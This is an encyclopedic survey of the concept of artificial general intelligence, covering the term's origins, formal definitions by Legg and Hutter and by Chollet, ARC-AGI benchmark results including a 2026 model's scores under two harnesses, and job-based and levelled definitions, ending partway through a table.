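# Artificial general intelligence as a concept: definitions, agency, self-improvement and origins in fiction

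## What AGI means and where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad rather than specialised intelligence, usually at or above the human level. The term also names the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to build such a machine. Researchers adopted it in the early 2000s, when most AI work was on programs for single tasks, and it now also appears in company charters, forecasts and defence policy. People who use the term have never agreed on what a machine would have to do to qualify, and some believe that AGI already exists. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in his online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last revised February 2026), treats all announcements that AGI exists as personal opinion because there is no shared definition to check them against.

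### Breadth and level of performance

AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is competent only in the kind of task its makers designed it for. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that gave the field its name, Pennachin and Goertzel list chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as typical cases. A narrow system can be extremely good at its task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess.

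Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of the best humans in nearly all fields. The statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" of this kind in 1965, in a passage that *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces a later scale in a collection of definitions. On that scale, superintelligence is at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

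A pocket calculator does not fit on a single scale running from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, because it is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. *AGI Progress Report* uses the calculator as a caution about language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, which can also beat people at some tasks while lacking many abilities that people can learn. In the weeks after its release in November 2022, ChatGPT could draft a letter, summarise an article and write a short program, often no better than a hurried student, and it regularly got long multiplications wrong. It had far more generality (the breadth of tasks or environments a system can handle) than the calculator, but performed far worse at multiplication.

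In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel also separates "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence". He concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and people aren't either. Pennachin and Goertzel observe that much of human intelligence serves the situations in which it evolved, such as vision, movement and social life. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting. "General" therefore cannot mean "able to do everything", and Wang says that no AGI research has ever proposed that as an objective. He quotes a formulation he and Goertzel gave in 2007, that an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

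### From general aims to specialised programs

The ambition behind AGI is much older than the term. On 31 August 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, studying what they called artificial intelligence. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, it is generally agreed that one of the four, the mathematician John McCarthy, coined that phrase in the proposal. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers named no particular application. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

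The proposal divides the work into seven topics: automatic computers, language, networks of artificial neurons, the theory of how large a calculation is, self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness as a source of creativity. The fifth topic, self-improvement, is covered in three sentences, which state that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things best described as improving itself, that some schemes for this already existed, and that it seemed possible to study the question abstractly. The proposal does not discuss how fast such a process might run or where it might end, which Good raised ten years later. The link between general intelligence and self-improvement therefore dates back to the field's founding document, though only as a research topic.

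In the proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues hoped for a significant advance on one or more of their problems if a well-chosen group worked on them for a summer. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) attributes a bolder expectation to McCarthy, that human-like general intelligence would arrive within a few months. Herbert Simon did predict, in a 1958 published speech also quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind within "a visible future".

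Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell had a program named for that aim, the General Problem Solver. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. The method worked on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and on sums in which letters stand for digits. Pennachin and Goertzel object that these are hardly general problems and that the program learned nothing from solving them. They are just as critical of later projects. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in the mid-1980s to write down all of common sense as statements in logic, but they say it drifted away from the original goal, though it yielded a useful database. They think Japan's Fifth Generation project failed because it lacked a theory of mind, and that other researchers wrongly concluded that building integrated general systems was inherently a bad idea. Pennachin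 and Goertzel were promoting an integrated system of their own, so they were judging competitors. Wang broadly agrees about the course of events, however, writing that mainstream AI turned to special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard.

One can defend that turn as ordinary scientific method, in which researchers solve the parts and then assemble them. Pennachin and Goertzel accept this only up to a point, because the best way to build a mental function in isolation is often not the best way to build it inside a complete system. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* goes further and argues that when engineers write a program to win at one game, its success is evidence of their intelligence more than its own, because they do the hard thinking and the program carries out the result. Many such successes need not lead to a machine that can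 handle a new problem unaided.

By the end of the 1990s, "artificial intelligence" mostly referred to work that the Dartmouth group would have seen as only part of its project. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, traces the popularity of "AGI" to researchers' frustration with this narrowing, particularly with projects like Deep Blue. Wang writes that many who adopted the term saw AGI as simply the original AI with a "G" added.

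### Two coinages

The first known use of the phrase came from outside that circle. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates the paper to November 1997. Gubrud argued that tiny machines able to copy themselves would let a state multiply its arsenal within days or even hours, and that factories run entirely by advanced AI would have a similar effect more slowly. Rivals of roughly equal strength would then each be under pressure to arm first and strike first. AI mattered to the argument because he thought people had always limited military production, since they tire, make mistakes, and sometimes refuse. He needed a term for what automation still lacked, "a general replacement for the human brain".

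Nobody in AI seems to have noticed when Gubrud used the term in 1997. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. *Who coined the term “AGI”?* says that he emailed friends for alternatives and that Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the echo of the "g factor", the psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* instead credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, with coining the term together. Both accounts are recollections of an informal exchange, published long afterwards, and the book does not show which is right.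 In their preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) write only that "we christen it", referring to a body of research that had no name. Either way, Gubrud used the term first. Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's paper a few years after choosing the title, and there is no sign that Legg knew of it, so the phrase probably has two independent origins.

Sources give conflicting dates for what followed. Goertzel dates his volume with Pennachin to 2005, Wang dates it to 2006, and many citations give 2007. The publisher's record lists the hardcover as published on 30 November 2006 and the electronic edition on 17 January 2007, with a 2007 copyright, which accounts for every date except 2005. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) dates the conference series from 2006, but the 2006 event was a workshop for about forty researchers. According to Wang, the conferences proper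 began in 2008 and a journal followed in 2009. Goertzel remembers meeting Gubrud at the second conference, in 2010, but if the series was annual from the start, the second conference was in 2009.

For some years the term AGI was used mainly by this small community, which held its own meetings because mainstream AI researchers did not share its outlook. After 2012, deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, began to produce striking results, and large companies started to describe their work as steps towards AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the term by comparing machines with human workers. Wang complains that since ChatGPT many people have treated AGI and language models as the same thing, unaware that the field includes other approaches and other meanings of the term. The term has also returned to Gubrud's subject, international security. In September 2025 the RAND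 Corporation, an American policy research organisation, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

### Rival labels

People often use three other terms for AGI, though each has a different meaning. "Strong AI", in the philosopher John Searle's sense, is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. "Human-level AI" is AI that matches people, whether or not it can do more. "Transformative AI" is any AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities.

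Confusion over "strong AI" is partly due to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who used the term for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel disliked this use because Searle had already given the term another meaning, and because it implies that every existing program is "weak", which is an odd description of Deep Blue. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) distinguishes AGI, which concerns broad cognitive capability, from strong AI, which also requires real mental states such as beliefs, desires and consciousness. Under these definitions, a machine could do everything a person can do, and Searle's question of whether it really has a mind would still be open.

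"Human-level AI" is harder to separate from AGI, and many writers do not distinguish the two. Goertzel and Pennachin thought it a poor target because human ability varies so much between kinds of task that a "level" is difficult to define for a machine designed differently. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes a hypothetical company that unveils a human-level AI. When a customer finds that it fails at various tasks, the makers explain that most people cannot do those tasks either. Taken literally, the label includes human limitations. *Generative AI vs. AGI* instead proposes "human-capable AGI" for a general system that can do at least whatever people can do with their intelligence.

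### What the first users meant by it

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud defines advanced AGI as AI that at least equals the brain in complexity and speed, can learn about the world in general and draw conclusions from what it has learned, and could replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples are running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He adds that such systems need not resemble the brain, be conscious, or have abilities irrelevant to the job.

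Goertzel and Pennachin instead defined AGI by how the system works. They meant AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and can learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. Their introductory chapter goes further and describes a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

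The two definitions classify some fairly simple cases differently. Software that could take over any post in an army or a factory, but followed every order and had no understanding of itself, would be AGI by Gubrud's definition but not by Goertzel and Pennachin's. A program with the abilities of a bright ten-year-old that understood its own workings, directed its own activity and kept learning unfamiliar things would plausibly meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which does not require human-level ability. It would not meet Gubrud's, because it could not do work such as planning a battle.

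The definitions also differ on agency, which means choosing actions over time and in changing circumstances to achieve a goal. Goertzel and Pennachin included it in the meaning of the term with the phrase "autonomous self-control". Gubrud did not, although some of the jobs he mentioned would be hard to do without it. Whoever runs a mine, for example, has to keep adjusting to events to maintain output. His definition leaves out autonomy, the freedom to act without human direction or approval, altogether. The automated war machine he feared was dangerous because it would obey at once, without the reluctance of human soldiers.

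Sources also differ on whether self-improvement is part of AGI or a result of it. Gubrud treated it as a likely result, because systems with human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning could work as engineers on their own successors. The publisher's description of Goertzel and Pennachin's book includes "self-improving" in what general intelligence is, along with "autonomous" and "self-reflective", but the definition in the preface requires only that the system learn.

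Within a few years, the field's own organisers had adopted a less demanding definition. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the foundations of AGI, describe it as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. They no longer mention self-understanding or autonomy, and they leave the precise definition to the field as a research question. In the 2007 preface, Goertzel and Pennachin had already recommended the mathematical work of two of their contributors, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, as a characterisation of general intelligence that does not depend on a human level.

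## General intelligence defined as achieving goals or learning new skills

Two influential definitions measure a system's intelligence without comparing it to people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) score a system by how well it achieves goals across a very wide range of situations. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) scores it by how efficiently it learns skills that nobody prepared it for. Goertzel credits Legg with the name AGI. François Chollet was at Google when he published his definition, which led to the ARC-AGI tests for AI systems.

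### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. IQ was unsuitable because it ranks a person against a population, and a population of machines would keep changing and might vary in ability by many orders of magnitude. They therefore condensed experts' definitions of intelligence into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part mathematically.

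They describe any test as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. It is given rewards instead of instructions because a machine may not understand language, just as an animal trainer uses food. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. A better agent also keeps track of the results and changes its guess if the coins seem biased. Almost any game or puzzle fits this scheme, but the scheme assumes that intelligence belongs to an agent with a goal, which is open to dispute.

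The measure itself is a single sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and μ (mu) is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Σ (sigma) adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

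Some environments must count for more than others because there are infinitely many of them, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence, so they want the measure to reward it on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

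Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 2, 3 and 4 bits, so that their weights are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others scores 0.25. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three scores 0.6 times the sum of the weights, or 0.2625, which is slightly higher.

Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue very low by the same reasoning. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue would score little in other environments. They rank it below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that program can exploit some regularity in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, is at the top of the scale. It always takes the action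 with the highest expected reward, given the same weights, but no computer could run it. The scale has no threshold for AGI, so it can be used to compare how general systems are but not to determine whether a system has become an AGI.

### The choice of language and the problem of computing the score

The length of a description depends on its language. Legg and Hutter call this language the reference machine because they define it as an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose the first of the three environments happens to take 1 bit to describe in a second language, instead of 2.

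| | First environment | Second environment | Third environment | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Reward to generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | |
| Weight in first language | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.2625 |
| Weight in second language | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.4125 |

The specialist is now ahead, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

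The standard defence is that a program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so changing the language changes the length of every description by at most the length of that program. This works well for measuring complexity, where a few bits hardly matter to a description a million bits long, but less well for weights, because each bit doubles or halves them. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between those would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

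Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the difference can be. Leike and Hutter take the first action that AIXI would choose and construct an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, which makes the description of every other environment only about ten bits longer. Under this new machine, AIXI, the best possible agent under the old one, scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

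Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, but it is difficult to find a principle for excluding them. They report that an earlier attempt to identify the most natural machines, by asking how easily each can simulate the others, failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another option is to accept only machines that are easy to translate into an agreed standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard, an objection that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats. The problem is specific to agents that act. A program that only predicts a sequence soon corrects a bad starting assumption because it sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent that wrongly assumes an action to be disastrous never tries it and so never learns that the assumption is wrong.

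Deep Blue would probably still rank low despite this criticism, since only an odd language would make chess one of the simplest things to describe. But the formula cannot reliably rank more closely matched capable systems until someone justifies a choice of machine.

A second objection is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although they can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. A practical test could sample environments and replace K, the length of the shortest description, with a computable measure that also counts how long a program takes to run.

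Legg and Hutter cite one test that already worked this way, the C-Test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, which asks people or programs to continue letter sequences of known complexity, such as a, d, g, j. It covers only prediction, not action. Legg and Veness tried to turn the full measure into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Any such test has to use a finite sample of environments in a particular language, so its designers still have to choose the reference machine.

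### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its score, regardless of how the agent achieves it. If an impossibly large table of ready-made answers did well in enough environments, they would call it intelligent. Chollet thinks this approach, which he finds throughout AI research, measures the wrong thing. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system almost any level of skill, but skill gained this way is weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

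Chollet's main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that could also have been used to learn many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may instead reflect its programmers' intelligence, as *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* also argues. Chollet therefore thinks critics of AI were right to stop calling each task intelligent as soon as a machine could do it, a habit often criticized as moving the goalposts.

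He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows before it meets the task, and experience is what it receives while learning. Generalising is difficult when the system must perform in situations very different from those it has practised. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after fifty hands and the other after five million. If they began with equally little relevant knowledge, the first is more intelligent with respect to that game. If its designers had written the winning strategy into it, reaching that standard in fifty hands would not show that it was more intelligent.

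Legg and Hutter had considered definitions of intelligence that mention efficiency and rejected them. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting hardware requirements, but Chollet is mainly concerned with how much information a system needs, and Legg and Hutter accept that their own measure rewards agents that learn quickly from little data. They disagree with Chollet mainly about whether to discount built-in knowledge, as he does.

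*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes efficient learning as one sign of intelligence, but probably not everything people mean by the word. For example, an experienced doctor may have stopped learning but still make excellent diagnoses. She would do well on a measure of achieved goals, but under Chollet's definition she would get credit only for how she acquired the skill.

### ARC-AGI and the results of GPT-6 Astra

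Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. To make comparisons between people and machines fair, Chollet designed the puzzles to need only knowledge close to what humans have from birth, such as the idea of an object. He tried to limit the value of past practice by making each puzzle new. A harder second version followed. In the 2025 competition, the best entry scored 24% on this version's private puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

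The third version replaces the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report published before the launch, calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and receives no instructions. It must work out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win, over a series of levels that combine the same mechanics in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) counts 135 games, of which 25 are public. The organisers hold back the other 110, half for their own evaluations and half for competitions.

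The score depends on the number of actions, which represents how much experience the player needed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the human count for a level by the machine's count and squares the result. If people need 10 actions, a machine that needs 100 gets 1% for the level, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. An unfinished level earns nothing. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for combining levels, which gives later ones more weight. In a game of three levels the weights are 1, 2 and 3, so a machine that completes the first two at human speed and fails the third scores 50%. The human count is the median among first-time players who completed the level. Excluding everyone who gave up makes it a somewhat demanding standard.

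Applying Chollet's definition therefore brings back the comparison with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It reports that Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 62.7% on the 55 games reserved for evaluation with the standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game.

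The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember between the many requests that make up a game. Under the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it grows long, so the model can build on earlier work instead of repeating it. On the runs that succeeded under both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, and was about 3.7 times faster. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

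TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The title goes too far, because a harness that only preserves a model's own work does not supply the solutions, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. TNW is right, however, to criticize the widely circulated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's figure came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it, and will publish both figures from now on.

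With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, in a statement on OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, called this effectively human parity on the benchmark. His organisation had expected people to still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes suggest that it managed this by working from a model of each game. It wrote down the positions of objects, the rules by which they interacted and the order of its planned moves in a compressed notation of its own.

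These results are strong evidence of efficient learning within the games, but they measure only part of Chollet's definition. The score does not count computation between moves, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, or anything the model learned before the game began. Keeping most of the games secret prevents models from memorising them, but a developer could still train a model on many similar games. Chollet warned about skill gained this way, and the number of actions would not reveal it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a person and a model may need equally few actions without having learned the same thing.

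ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system was one. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. Much of what people learn to do has none of these properties. Someone who starts a business or raises a child has to decide what would count as success, and the same action does not always have the same result. The series is meant to find tasks that people can learn easily and machines cannot. Failure on such a task shows that a gap exists, but a gap may remain even after a machine succeeds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly objects that tests of this kind may measure an aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

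### The objection that no intelligence is general

Both definitions assume that some systems are more general than others. The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yann LeCun rejected the idea of general intelligence on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He said people are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search through many possible continuations. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. She argues that minds have different capacities that trade off against one another, such as exploring new possibilities and efficiently using what they already know.

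Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said the brain is still general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that humans had invented chess than troubled by how they play it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote and which proposes replacing the term AGI, answers that nobody has unlimited time and memory. With limited resources, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they do not notice the rest. This argument seems stronger than Hassabis's, because an ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable given enough time and memory, and hardly anyone would call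 it generally intelligent for that reason.

Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because an agent with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost none to each. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem requires equal weights for all problems, whereas their definition uses unequal ones. Unequal weighting also largely answers the energy argument. Environments with short descriptions have most of the weight, so an agent can score well by handling those and neglecting nearly all the others. No agent can be perfect, but one can still be more general than another. The measure also doesn't assume that humans would score highly. Legg and Hutter describe the brain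 as quite specialised, and wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

Goldfeder and colleagues complain that Chollet contradicts himself by calling human intelligence general and then admitting that it is "general" only in a limited sense. This objection applies to his choice of word but not to his measure, since he always defines efficiency over a stated range of tasks. They also want to judge AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, which is close to what he proposes. Their favourite example is much weaker under his definition. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because an ordinary computer can beat him. Chollet would ask how many games each needed to learn, and what the programmers had told the computer beforehand. LeCun's point about memory still shows that people cannot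 learn some skills however much they practise, so they learn efficiently only over a limited range of tasks.

The objection therefore rules out a system that is general without qualification, but neither definition needs one. A system can still be general relative to a choice of tasks, and both definitions depend heavily on that choice. Legg and Hutter make it when they pick a reference machine, and Chollet makes it when he sets the scope. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues formally that AGI has no meaning independent of a distribution of tasks, and that a very small change in the distribution can be enough for a system to stop qualifying. On his account, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, what counts as good performance and what resources the system may use.

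## General intelligence defined by comparison with people

Many definitions of AGI use what people can do to decide which tasks count. In 1950, Alan Turing made the best-known early proposal, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reject this as a test of AGI because language models already pass some versions of it and it often shows only how easy people are to fool. Later definitions compare machines with people at paid work, on a broad set of cognitive tasks or on intelligence tests. Anyone who applies these definitions still has to choose which people and tasks to use, and those choices decide most difficult cases.

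### Paid work

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test. AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could track progress by the fraction of jobs that machines perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 job titles, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody could automate all of these jobs, and replied that human-level AI has to mean automating all of them, since humans do them all.

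No single human does all of them, however. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests turning the test into a set of vocational exams, one for each job on an agreed list. MIRI admits that this is a little unfair, because probably nobody could pass every exam on a long list. But it argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence could train much faster. This defence shifts the test from the jobs a system can do to the jobs it could learn, which is closer to Chollet's definition.

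Nilsson did want physical work to count. In *The Future of Work*, he says his research aims to automate every human task, "cognitive as well as physical". About eight of his 22 sample jobs are mainly manual, so software without a body could do at most about fourteen of them, or 64%. Weighting the jobs by number of workers or by pay would give a different figure.

According to MIRI, he first required programs to perform people's jobs, and then relaxed this to ask only whether anyone could automate them. He did so partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

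OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard than Nilsson's acceptable performance, but it applies only to most work. The definition does not specify whether a system must outperform the average worker or the best one, or whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include manual work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence of what a charter written three years earlier meant. They also note that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value, and that a system produces value only once somebody deploys it. A program that could replace radiologists would produce no such value in a country that prohibited its use, though it would be just as capable there.

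Automation can also change whether a machine meets the definition, because it changes prices. Suppose that people spend $60 of every $100 on desk work and $40 on manual work, and that a machine outperforms humans at all of the desk work and none of the manual work. The machine meets the charter's definition because desk work makes up 60% of spending. Competition between suppliers of such machines then cuts the price of desk work to a tenth. If customers buy the same amount as before, they spend $6 on desk work and $40 on manual work, so desk work falls to 13% of spending. The machine can do everything it could do before, but it no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If customers bought ten times as much desk work at the new price, the share would stay at 60%. Fixing the list of jobs and their prices at a particular date would avoid the problem, but the list would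 gradually become out of date.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test that is easier to check. An AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within several months. A lucky or highly specialised trading program might pass. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on a long, complicated real-world task, but worry that making profit the only target could encourage harmful behaviour.

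Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI because he considers it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he instead described "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It would have the tools available to a person working remotely, including video, a keyboard and the internet, and could complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

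Amodei therefore sets a much higher standard than Nilsson for mental work and drops the requirement to do manual work without existing equipment. "Most relevant fields" is as open to interpretation as "most economically valuable work". His description also includes enough computing power to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Read literally, this means the same model could count as powerful AI in a large data centre but not in a small one.

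### Levels of AGI

Some proposed tests use one demanding activity instead of a list of jobs. In the coffee test, a robot has to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee. In another test, a robot has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The risk is that someone finds a specialised way to do the chosen task. MIRI cites Good, who wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people very close to building his ultraintelligent machine. Deep Blue later reached that strength without bringing people close to such a machine.

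Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine existing definitions and proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. They rate a system by its performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The scale requires only non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The rating depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has deployed it.

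| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
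| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

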